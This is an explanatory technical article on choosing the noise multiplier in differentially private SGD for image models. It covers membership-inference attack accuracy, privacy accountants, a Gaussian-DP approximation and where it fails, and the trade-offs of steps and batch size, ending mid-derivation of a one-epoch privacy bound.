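# Choosing the noise multiplier in DP-SGD: how much privacy added noise buys, and what it costs image models

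## What the noise multiplier does in DP-SGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a neural network on sensitive records so that the finished network reveals little about any one of them. Unlike ordinary training, it limits how much a single record can contribute to each update and adds random noise to the update. The noise multiplier, written σ, sets the amount of noise relative to that limit. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) developed the version most people now use in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small labelled images.

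Networks trained without such protection leak information about their training data, because training adjusts thousands or millions of parameters to fit the data, and some of that fit is to individual records rather than to general patterns. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) gives credit card numbers as an example of what a model can retain verbatim. Image classifiers leak too, even though they output only a label. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a powerful attacker reconstructed training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Membership inference is a more modest attack that tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training set, which can be damaging enough if the set consists of cancer patients. The theory also rests on this attack, because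 an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the set has learned nothing that came from it.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of any particular trained model. Take two datasets that are identical except that one holds an extra record, and run the same randomised training on each. The procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′ (taken either way round) and every set S of possible results,

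$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small slack δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10.

*How to DP-fy ML*, a 2023 survey for practitioners by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, explains why δ should be well below 1/N, where N is the number of records. A procedure could satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee and still expose each record outright with probability δ, which would expose δN records on average. De and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so this worst case would expose an average of 0.5 images. Gaussian noise does not fail in this way, because when it misses the ε bound, it still meets a somewhat looser one.

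For image classifiers, "one record" usually means one labelled image, so a person who contributed twenty photographs gets a guarantee for each photograph and a much weaker one for all twenty together. Some papers compare datasets in which one record is replaced, rather than added or removed. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the replacement version roughly twice as strong at the same ε, so values of ε from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

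### One training step

DP-SGD adds noise during training because it is easy to bound how much one record can affect a single step. The alternative is to train normally and add noise to the final parameters. Abadi and colleagues note that nobody has a useful tight bound on how much one record can change those parameters, and that enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Each example has a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. DP-SGD works on these gradients as follows.

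1. Sample: each of the N examples joins the batch independently with probability q, so the batch holds B = qN examples on average.
2. Clip: any example's gradient longer than a fixed length C, the clipping norm, shrinks to length C. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B, and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

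Steps 2 to 5 use the noisy average

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i\in \text{batch}}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before summing the gradients. Clipping only the averaged gradient, as many people do to keep ordinary training stable, doesn't limit any one example's share of the average.

For a fixed noise multiplier σ, the clipping norm C doesn't affect privacy. One example can change the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio between them is 1/σ for any C. De and colleagues use this to simplify tuning. They divide the clipped gradients by C and include that factor in the step size, which leaves privacy unchanged. C still affects learning, because heavy clipping distorts the average gradient.

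The optimiser uses the average gradient, whose noise has standard deviation σC/B after the division by B, or σ/B in units of the clipping norm. A run with σ = 1 and batches of 1,000 therefore has the same amount of noise in its average gradient as a run with σ = 2 and batches of 2,000. In the second run, however, twice as much noise masks each participating record's contribution. The larger batch requires twice the computation per step, and with the dataset unchanged each record also takes part twice as often, so the privacy gain over the whole run is smaller than the doubling of σ suggests.

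A large batch size B is almost necessary because DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the summed gradient. In a network with a million parameters, at σ = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000C, while each example's clipped gradient has a length of at most C. The sum of B clipped gradients has a length of at most BC, so it can be longer than the noise vector only if B is more than about 1,000.

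### What an attacker can tell from one step

An attacker has to contend with the noise in only one of the million directions. Suppose training consists of one step with no random sampling, so the target record is in the batch if it is in the dataset. Suppose also that the attacker knows every other record and sees the noisy sum. They can compute the other clipped gradients and subtract them, which leaves either pure noise or noise plus the target's clipped gradient, which in the worst case has length exactly C. The attacker also knows the direction of that gradient, so they measure the remainder along it and divide by σC. The result is a single number, drawn from the standard normal distribution N(0,1) if the target was absent and from N(1/σ,1), the same bell curve shifted by 1/σ, if the target was present.

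If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to guess "member" whenever the number is likelier under membership than under absence, as *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) derives. Two bell curves of equal width cross halfway between their centres, so the attacker guesses "member" above 1/(2σ) and "non-member" below it. Either way the guess is right with probability

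$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. That comes to about 84% at σ = 0.5, 69% at σ = 1, 60% at σ = 2 and 55% at σ = 4, against 50% for a coin toss. The returns diminish quickly. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes 15 points off the attacker's accuracy, going from 1 to 2 takes 9, and going from 2 to 4 takes 5. From σ = 1 upwards the attacker's edge over the coin is close to 20/σ percentage points, so it shrinks steadily and never reaches zero. Downwards, things get bad fast: at σ = 0.25 the attacker is right 98% of the time.

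Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake alike, and an attacker may not. Someone who wants to be sure about a few people will raise the threshold, accept many missed members (false negatives), and make very few false accusations (false positives). The trade-off curve records the whole range of options: for each false positive rate α, it gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can reach. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, built a definition of privacy on these curves. For two bell curves a distance μ apart the trade-off curve is

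$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),$$

and a procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling its outputs apart, with and without any one record, is at least this hard. For the single unsampled step, μ is simply 1/σ. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3 they regard privacy as basically gone, since an attacker can hold both error rates to 7% at once.

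In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) tabulate what different values of μ allow. The last two columns below come from their figures, and the rest come from the formulas above.

| σ (one unsampled step) | μ | Best attack accuracy | Members caught at 1% false positives | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 84% | 37% | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 9.2% | 4.4 |
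| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 3.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 55% | 1.9% | 0.93 |

The row for σ = 0.5 shows how much a single (ε, δ) pair leaves out. On its own, ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow an attack with 99.995% accuracy, but the full curve behind that pair allows at most 84%. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found the same gap in a real configuration from De and colleagues, with σ = 9.4, 2,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.33. At a 10% false positive rate, the exact curve limits the share of members an attack can identify to 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow 99.95%. On their measure of misfit, a single μ was off by only 0.1% for that run, against 21.7% for the pair. According to *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024), a developer who translates a tolerable attack risk into (ε,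 δ) before choosing σ adds more noise than the target requires, which makes the model worse.

### Many steps and random batches

Real training takes thousands of steps, and each one gives the attacker another observation of the same record with fresh noise, so the attacker can reduce the noise by averaging. For steps without sampling, Dong and colleagues show that the squares of the μ values add up, so T steps at the same σ give μ = √T/σ. Sixteen steps at σ = 4 leak as much as one step at σ = 1. Sander and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models for 2,500 steps. Without sampling, a run of that length would need σ = 50 to get down even to the borderline μ = 1.

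Random sampling makes smaller noise multipliers workable. A record left out of a batch has no influence on that step, and the attacker does not know which records were included. In the single-step test, a member's number comes from the shifted bell curve with probability q, and otherwise from the same curve as a non-member's. The best threshold stays the same, and the attacker's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by q. At σ = 1 and q = 0.01, that advantage falls from 19 percentage points to 0.19. This works only if the batch is chosen truly at random and kept secret.

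Each training step causes a small privacy loss, and these losses do not simply add up over thousands of steps. Practitioners therefore use a privacy accountant, a procedure that computes an (ε, δ) guarantee from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T.

### The attacker behind the guarantee

These calculations assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every record except the one in question, and who has unlimited computing power. Abadi and colleagues also let the attacker control the other records, which is plausible when strangers supply the data. The attacker also sees every noisy update, because privacy accounting adds up the loss from each step as if its result were public. The guarantee therefore covers the release of every intermediate model as well as the final one.

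Most real attackers see far less, often only the finished model's predictions. Ponomareva and colleagues review experiments that attack models to measure how much this matters. When the attacker could watch the intermediate updates, measured leakage came close to the theoretical limit. When the attacker saw only the final model's predictions, a large gap remained between measured leakage and the limit, even under strong attacks. The theoretical limit is therefore often a poor forecast of actual leakage. But nobody can tell from the gap alone how much of it is real protection and how much would disappear with better attacks.

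### How small ε should be

Ponomareva and colleagues sort ε targets into three tiers, assuming that each person contributes one record or that the guarantee covers all of a person's records together. The definition of differential privacy itself justifies calling an ε of at most 1 strong protection. Values up to 10 are "reasonable", a goal the survey describes as "currently undocumented but still widely used". Above 10 there is little or no formal guarantee, and a developer needs other evidence, such as audits, before releasing the model. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a newer guide with several of the same contributors, keeps the boundaries at 1 and 10.

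The value ε = 10 has no special mathematical significance. The survey acknowledges that a factor of 22,026 (e¹⁰) is not particularly strong privacy, but defends the middle tier on two other grounds. First, complex models tend to keep acceptable accuracy around ε = 10, and Google released a Spanish next-word predictor for its phone keyboard at ε = 8.9. Second, private training at ε = 320 cut the success of attempts to extract training text from large language models by a factor of fifteen, and one experiment found markedly less memorisation even at ε = 10⁹.

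Those attackers, however, had the harder task of recovering a whole record while knowing little about the rest of the data. The definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other record and only has to determine whether one particular record was included. When experimenters gave attackers that kind of knowledge, the attacks did almost as well as ε allows. Extraction results are therefore good evidence that a large ε protects against extraction, but weak evidence that it protects against membership inference.

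The tiers are easier to interpret in terms of μ. Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious conversion from the original definition, which has no δ. The strong tier's limit of ε = 1 then becomes μ = 0.2, at which the best attack is right 54% of the time. At the top of the middle tier, with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a run with a Gaussian trade-off curve has μ = 2, and the best attack is right 84% of the time. A developer who accepts that level is assuming that no real attacker will know as much as the definition supposes.

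## How the guarantee changes with noise, steps and sampling rate

Most developers run a privacy accountant backwards, fixing ε and δ, choosing a batch size and training length, and then searching for the smallest σ that stays within the limit. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, did this for CIFAR-10 and two easier image datasets. They set ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, picked a number of epochs (passes over the data), and computed the σ that would reach the limit exactly at the end of training, so longer training required more noise in every step.

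The extra noise needed to keep the same guarantee over more steps depends on the current value of σ. Ten times as many steps can require three times as much noise, or less than one and a half times as much. The extra noise needed for a smaller ε varies just as widely. The explanation starts with how much a single step reveals about the training data.

### The privacy loss of a single step

An accountant tracks the privacy loss. For any outcome of training, this is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability with the target record in the dataset to its probability without it. At a loss of 0, the attacker learns nothing from the outcome about whether the record was present. At a loss of 2, the outcome was 7.4 times as likely with the record present.

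For one step, the outcome is the attacker's number z, drawn from N(0,1), or from N(1/σ,1) if the batch includes the target. That happens with probability q, so the loss is

$$L(z)=\log\!\Big(1-q+q\,e^{\,z/\sigma-1/(2\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

Each step has fresh noise and a fresh draw of the batch, so the losses of the T steps add up to a total loss Y. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the formula that turns the distribution of Y, with the record present, into a guarantee:

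$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;1-e^{\varepsilon-Y})\big].$$

Only outcomes with a total loss Y above ε contribute to δ, and those just above it contribute very little. The distribution of Y is hard to compute because Y is a sum of thousands of random terms. Accountants differ in how much information about that distribution they keep.

### One run, four accountants

Abadi and colleagues analyzed a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000 (100 epochs) at δ = 10⁻⁵. Its ε has since come down several times without any change to the training, which makes it a good test case.

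The crudest method adds up the guarantees of the steps. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. This assumes the worst privacy loss at every step. Strong composition theorems account for how high and low losses partly cancel, so ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when each step leaks little. For the test run, strong composition gives ε = 9.34. This bound is still looser than necessary because it uses only an (ε, δ) pair for each step and ignores the shape of Gaussian noise.

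Abadi and colleagues' method, the moments accountant, gives 1.26. It computes the average of e^{λL} for a range of positive λ. The logarithms of these averages add from step to step. Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a positive quantity can be large, then turns the total into a limit on δ.

Rényi accounting is the same calculation in tidier notation, with an order α = λ + 1. The cost of one step at order α is

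$$g_\alpha(\sigma,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\alpha L(z)}\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

and the guarantee for the whole run, in the form Sander and colleagues use to explain it, is

$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha>1}\;\Big(T\,g_\alpha(\sigma,q)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\Big).$$

Every α gives a valid ε, so the accountant computes ε for many values of α and keeps the smallest. As α rises, the term for δ shrinks and the term for the steps grows. For the test run, α = 2 gives 0.06 for the steps and 11.5 for δ, so ε = 11.6. At α = 50, the δ term is only 0.23, but the steps term is 1.67 because a high α gives great weight to rare, large privacy losses. The smallest ε is 1.26, near α = 20, where the two terms are about equal. This matches Abadi and colleagues' figure.

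The last step of that calculation throws something away, since one order α can't capture a whole distribution. A sharper conversion appeared in 2020:

$$\varepsilon=T\,g_\alpha+\log\!\Big(1-\frac1\alpha\Big)-\frac{\log(\delta\alpha)}{\alpha-1}.$$

With the same per-step costs, it brings the test run down to about 1.04.

Numerical accountants avoid the loss by computing the distribution of Y itself, called the privacy loss distribution. They divide the range of possible losses into a fine grid and compute each value's probability for one step. *Connect the Dots* (2022) explains that the distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions, which a fast Fourier transform computes quickly. Gopi and colleagues' version runs in time that grows as √T, compared with T^1.5 for the best earlier method. It also returns upper and lower bounds on ε, which are nearly equal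 in their DP-SGD example. For the test run, the exact ε is about 0.94, a quarter below the 2016 figure.

A developer satisfied with ε = 1.26 can use the improvement to add less noise instead. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) lists the smallest σ for some sixty configurations, most of them from published training studies. It uses numerically exact accounting for Poisson sampling, in which each example joins each batch independently. With q = 0.01, 10,000 steps, ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 3.12. Abadi and colleagues needed σ = 4, so the change in accounting alone reduces the noise by 22%.

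The saving is smaller in runs with more noise. De and colleagues' run with σ = 9.4 has ε = 8.0 under Rényi accounting with the sharper conversion, and 7.4 under exact accounting (both at δ = 10⁻⁵). Dong and Özgür give σ = 8.84 for ε = 8, which is 6% less noise. De and colleagues used Rényi accounting, through the TensorFlow Privacy library. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) describes Rényi accounting as the most widely used method since 2016, and reports that numerical accounting allowed less noise at the same ε. Values of ε from those years are valid but pessimistic, so comparing one with a newer value can make an old method look worse than it was.

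At low noise, Rényi and numerical accounting can give very different bounds. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) gives both for a Poisson-sampled run of 1,000 steps at σ = 0.8. At ε = 1, Rényi accounting gives δ ≤ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ and numerical accounting gives δ ≤ 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, more than 3,000 times smaller. At ε = 4, however, the numerical bound is larger than the Rényi one, which the paper attributes to numerical instability when δ is very small. Since both are upper bounds, a developer can compute both and use the smaller.

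In *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, Bok (2026) studied a setting in which Rényi accounting has a theoretical advantage over numerical accounting. Batches have a fixed size, and the guarantee compares datasets in which one record is replaced. Researchers call numerical accountants "lossless" because they keep the whole loss distribution, but these accountants have to start from a pair of worst-case distributions that is at least as bad as real training at every ε at once. No single pair of the simple Gaussian kind meets that requirement here, so the accountant has to combine two, and the combination gets looser as steps accumulate. A Rényi bound needs a pair that covers only one order α, so it can start from a milder one.

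Over long runs, this advantage can outweigh what Rényi accounting loses in the final conversion. Bok found that Rényi accounting gave smaller ε values than the lossless accountants across a range of noise levels and sampling rates, though not for short runs. In Bok's large-T limit, at σ = 2, the combined pair has an effective μ about 17% larger than the milder pair's. Opacus and JAX-Privacy, two of the main libraries for private training, offer both kinds of accountant.

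### A formula for μ

Privacy accountants compute the guarantee but don't show why it changes. The reasons are easier to see in an approximation that takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose the target record is absent, so that z is standard normal. The exponential inside the loss, w = e^{z/σ − 1/(2σ²)}, then has mean 1 and variance e^{1/σ²} − 1. The likelihood ratio for one step is 1 − q + qw, so its variance is q²(e^{1/σ²} − 1). When the ratio stays close to 1, its logarithm, the privacy loss, has nearly the same variance. Over T independent steps the variance is T times as large, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many small independent terms is close to a bell curve. For two bell curves a distance μ apart, the privacy loss follows a bell curve with variance μ², a standard fact that *Counting on Dummies* (2026) also relies on. Setting the two variances equal gives

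$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\,\big(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\big)}.$$

*Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula from a central limit theorem for trade-off curves that Dong and colleagues had proved. When σ is large, e^{1/σ²} − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ ≈ q√T/σ, which is q times the value without sampling, √T/σ. As σ shrinks, e^{1/σ²} − 1 grows much faster than 1/σ², from 0.12 at σ = 3 to 1.7 at σ = 1 and 54 at σ = 0.5.

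The conversion from μ to the standard guarantee is exact:

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big).$$

To get ε for a chosen δ one has to solve this numerically. *Counting on Dummies* gives the leading terms for very small δ,

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\mu\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

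which is handy for mental arithmetic but runs high. At μ = 1.5 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷ it gives 9.1, where the exact conversion gives 7.9. Its main use is to show that ε is roughly proportional to μ when μ is small and grows a little faster than μ when μ is large.

### What one per cent more noise buys

With the formula it is easy to work out how sensitive μ is to σ. Write x = 1/σ². Then μ is proportional to the square root of eˣ − 1, and raising σ by 1% lowers x by 2%. The percentage fall in μ is therefore

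$$\frac12\cdot 2x\cdot\frac{e^x}{e^x-1}=\frac{x\,e^x}{e^x-1}.$$

Raising σ by 1% reduces leakage by about 1.06% at σ = 3, 1.6% at σ = 1 and 4.1% at σ = 0.5. The reduction stays near 1% at high noise and grows quickly as σ falls below 1. With the batch size fixed, the same 1% increase in σ always adds 1% to the noise in the average gradient.

Two training runs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images show the difference. The large-batch run uses B = 4,096 and T = 2,500, so q = 0.082 and q√T = 4.1. The small-batch run uses B = 128 for 10 epochs, so q = 0.00256, T = 3,906 and q√T = 0.16. In both cases, σ increases by 10%.

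| Run | σ | μ from the formula | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Best attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 4,096, 2,500 steps | 3.0 | 1.40 | 6.5 | 76% |
| B = 4,096, 2,500 steps | 3.3 | 1.27 | 5.8 | 74% |
| B = 128, 3,906 steps | 0.50 | 1.17 | 5.3 | 72% |
| B = 128, 3,906 steps | 0.55 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 66% |

Raising σ by a tenth lowers μ by 9.5% in the large-batch run and by 30% in the small-batch run. The second drop is smaller than the 41% implied by the sensitivity of μ to σ at σ = 0.50, because that sensitivity falls as σ rises to 0.55. On these figures, the small-batch run looks like the better choice. It makes 10 passes over the data, against 205 for the large-batch run, and at σ = 0.55 it reaches a much lower ε with less than a fifth of the noise multiplier.

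That reading is wrong in two ways. The noise in each optimiser update scales with σ/B, and 0.55/128 is nearly six times 3.0/4,096. The values of ε in the last two rows are also too low.

### Where the formula fails

Bu and colleagues proved that the formula becomes exact in the limit where T grows without bound, q√T approaches a constant and σ stays fixed, which requires q to shrink towards zero. For any actual run, the formula is an estimate that can overstate or understate the privacy loss, and at low σ it understates it.

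The bell-curve approximation fails when single-step losses are large relative to the total. Suppose the target is in the batch and the noise falls three standard deviations in the attacker's favour. In the large-batch run at σ = 3, the loss from that step is 0.14, which is small beside a total of about 6, and the sum of thousands of such terms is close to a bell curve. In the small-batch run at σ = 0.5, the same deviation gives a loss of 2.2. Three such steps would together exceed an ε of 6, and the record takes part only about ten times in the whole run. A few rare steps therefore determine the upper tail of the total, which sets δ, and a bell curve with the right variance makes that tail too thin.

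Dong and Özgür's exact figures for Poisson sampling let us measure the error. Their convention is to replace one record with a blank that contributes no gradient. Ponomareva and colleagues treat this as equivalent to removing the record, so the values of ε are comparable with those above. In the table, k = qT is the expected number of times each example is sampled.

| T | k | δ | σ | Exact ε | μ from the formula | ε from that μ |
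|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 391 | 5 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.566 | 8 | 1.18 | 5.2 |
| 391 | 5 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.772 | 3 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 3,906 | 50 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.803 | 8 | 1.54 | 7.2 |
| 3,906 | 50 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.32 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 205 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.42 | 8 | 1.64 | 7.9 |
| 2,500 | 205 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.58 | 8 | 1.65 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 205 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.37 | 8 | 1.50 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 205 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 27.7 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.0 |

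The formula is accurate to within a few per cent when σ is above about 1.3. At σ = 0.566 it gives ε = 5.2, but the true value is 8. Another of Dong and Özgür's configurations, with ten participations, 6,250 steps and δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, resembles the small-batch CIFAR-10 run. It needs σ = 0.609 for ε = 3, but the formula would give ε = 1.8 at that noise level.

Papers disagree about the gap between the formula and the moments accountant. Bu and colleagues trained digit classifiers on MNIST at values of σ between 1.3 and 0.5 and computed ε both ways. At σ = 0.7, 45 epochs and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gave 5.07 and the moments accountant gave 7.10. They attributed the gap to slack in the moments accountant and suggested using it to reduce the noise and improve accuracy. Gopi and colleagues then computed the true ε for a run with σ = 0.8, q = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and found that Rényi accounting gave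 a value well above it and the formula gave one well below.

Part of Bu and colleagues' gap was real slack, and part was error in the formula. Their theorem holds in the limit, but runs at these noise levels are too far from the limit to use it for setting σ. For the run with T = 391 and k = 5, solving the formula for σ gives 0.51 for ε = 8 and 0.67 for ε = 3, but the exact requirements are 0.566 and 0.772. A developer who used either of the formula's values would release a model with a weaker guarantee than stated.

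The figures below are exact values from Dong and Özgür, but the formula is still the best way to understand why σ changes as it does.

### The price of a smaller ε

For a run with T = 1,000, k = 205 (so q is about 0.2) and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, the noise multipliers for ε = 8, 4, 2 and 1 are 4.37, 7.89, 14.7 and 27.7. Halving ε from 8 to 4 requires 81% more noise, from 4 to 2 requires 86% more, and from 2 to 1 requires 88% more.

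At these noise levels μ is almost exactly proportional to 1/σ, so halving μ would take twice the noise. Halving ε takes a little less because ε grows faster than μ. Some of this faster growth comes from the μ²/2 term, which matters at ε = 8 but hardly at all at ε = 1. The rest comes from the other term, whose multiplier, worked back from the exact figures, falls from about 4.6 at ε = 8 to 4.2 at ε = 1.

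With T = 391, k = 5 and δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, lowering ε from 8 to 3 requires raising σ from 0.566 to 0.772, an increase of 36%. With T = 2,000, k = 655 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the same reduction in ε requires raising σ from 8.84 to 20.4, an increase of 131%.

To lower ε from 8 to 3, μ has to fall by a factor of about 2.3 in both runs. In the heavy-noise run, σ must rise by the same factor. In the light-noise run, μ depends on e^{1/σ²}, which drops steeply as σ increases, so a modest rise in σ is enough. Between ε = 8 and ε = 3, each 1% increase in noise reduced ε by an average of 3.2% in the light-noise run and 1.2% in the heavy-noise run. The formula is therefore right that ε falls faster with added noise when σ is low, even though it gets the value of ε wrong there.

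A developer working at σ = 0.57 and ε = 8 should probably consider slightly higher noise before settling, because a small increase there improves the privacy guarantee much more than it would at σ = 9.

### The price of more steps

Without sampling, μ is proportional to √T/σ, so keeping μ the same over ten times as many steps takes √10, or about 3.2, times the noise. Developers often apply this square-root rule to DP-SGD, and it works well when σ is large. At a sampling rate of 0.33, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, going from 250 steps to 906 raises the required σ from 19.4 to 36.9, a factor of 1.90, which matches √(906/250).

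At low σ, the rule badly overstates how much extra noise more steps require. With q fixed at 0.0128 and δ at 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, going from 391 steps to 3,906 raises σ from 0.566 to 0.803 at ε = 8 (42% more noise) and from 0.772 to 1.32 at ε = 3 (71% more).

To keep μ fixed over ten times the steps, e^{1/σ²} − 1 has to fall to a tenth of its value. When σ is large, that quantity is close to 1/σ², so σ has to grow by a factor of about √10. When σ is small, the quantity falls much faster than 1/σ² as σ rises, so a smaller increase is enough. A tighter guarantee needs a larger σ, which is why the extra steps require a larger percentage increase in σ at ε = 3 than at ε = 8. The formula somewhat overestimates these increases, predicting 92% at ε = 3 and 50% at ε = 8, because it underestimates how much noise the shorter run needs.

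Stopping early is also a limited remedy for a run with too little noise. Cutting the steps from 3,906 to 391 removes nine tenths of the training but lowers the σ required for ε = 8 by only 30%.

Gopi and colleagues note that if accounting lowers ε from 2 to 1, training can run for four times as many epochs within the original budget. This follows when ε is roughly proportional to √T. At low σ, the number of epochs can increase even more, since μ grows only with √T but ε is less sensitive to extra steps than to a small cut in noise. A slight increase in σ can therefore allow many more steps.

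### The price of a larger batch

Changing the batch size changes q, and what happens next depends on what stays fixed.

If the number of steps stays fixed, doubling the batch size B doubles q, and each example takes part twice as often. With T = 391, ε = 8 and δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, doubling k from 5 to 10 raises the required σ from 0.566 to 0.691, or 22%. Since B has doubled, the noise in the average gradient, σ/B, falls by 39%. This benefit disappears at high σ, where μ is close to q√T/σ. There σ has to double along with q, so σ/B stays the same while the computation per step doubles. Sander and colleagues found that ε depends almost entirely on q√T/σ when σ is above about 2.

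If the number of passes over the data stays fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the total computation is unchanged. It helps to rewrite the formula with q = k/T:

$$\mu\approx k\,\sqrt{\frac{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1}{T}}.$$

With k = 205, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a run of 10,000 steps needs σ = 1.42. Making the batch four times as large cuts the run to 2,500 steps and raises the required σ to 2.58. The formula gives a similar value, σ = 2.59, because e^{1/σ²} − 1 has to fall to a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.16. Although the noise multiplier rises by 82%, the noise in the average gradient falls by 55% because the batch is four times as large.

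That trade improves as batches get smaller. Dong and Özgür list four runs of ten passes over the data at ε = 3 and δ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The last column below compares each run's σ/B with that of the run with the largest batches, assuming the same dataset size.

| Steps | Sampling rate | σ | Noise in the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 0.051 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 391 | 0.026 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| 781 | 0.013 | 0.855 | 2.6 |
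| 6,250 | 0.0016 | 0.609 | 15 |

More steps give the optimiser more chances to average noise away. Going from 195 steps to 6,250 could make up for a factor of √32, or 5.7, but the noise per step has grown by a factor of 15. Cutting the batch to a thirty-second of its size has lowered σ by only about half, because e^{1/σ²} grows so quickly at small σ that σ can hardly go lower without breaking the guarantee. The bottom row is by far the hardest of the four settings for the optimiser, although its low noise multiplier makes it look the easiest.

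## The noise level below which one epoch cannot be private

For a single pass over the data, there is a noise multiplier below which DP-SGD leaks substantially in the worst case, whichever accountant the developer uses. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derived this threshold for shuffled training, in which the program shuffles the dataset at the start of each epoch and splits it into M batches of equal size. Most training code forms its batches this way. They conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy against the standard attacker with high accuracy. They prove the privacy part of this claim but support the accuracy part with training experiments, which are much weaker evidence.

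### Separation

Ertan and van Dijk measure leakage by the separation κ, the largest distance between the trade-off curve and random guessing. Someone who guesses at random and wrongly accuses a share α of non-members will miss a share 1 − α of members, so random guessing is a straight line. If the best attack at false positive rate α has false negative rate f(α), it lies below that line by 1 − α − f(α). The distance at right angles to the line is smaller by a factor of √2:

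$$\kappa=\max_{\alpha}\frac{1-\alpha-f(\alpha)}{\sqrt2}.$$

The separation κ is 0 under perfect privacy and rises to 1/√2, or about 0.71, when the attacker is always right. The best attack accuracy is 1/2 + κ/√2, so at κ = 0.1 the attacker is right 57% of the time. Unlike μ, κ has no rule for combining epochs, and the theorem covers only one epoch.

### The largest of M numbers

In a shuffled epoch, each record takes part in exactly one step. The attacker subtracts everyone else's gradients, as in the single-step test, and is left with M numbers, one for each step. These are all standard normal draws if the target is absent, but if it is present, one of them has mean 1/σ, and the attacker doesn't know which.

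The attacker in the proof uses only the largest of these numbers and guesses "member" if it exceeds 1/σ. A member's shifted number exceeds 1/σ half the time, because its noise is positive half the time. A non-member produces a false positive only if at least one of M standard normal draws exceeds 1/σ. Each draw exceeds t with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$. At t = √(2 ln M) this bound is 1/(M√(4π ln M)), so across M draws the false positive rate is at most 1/√(4π ln M).

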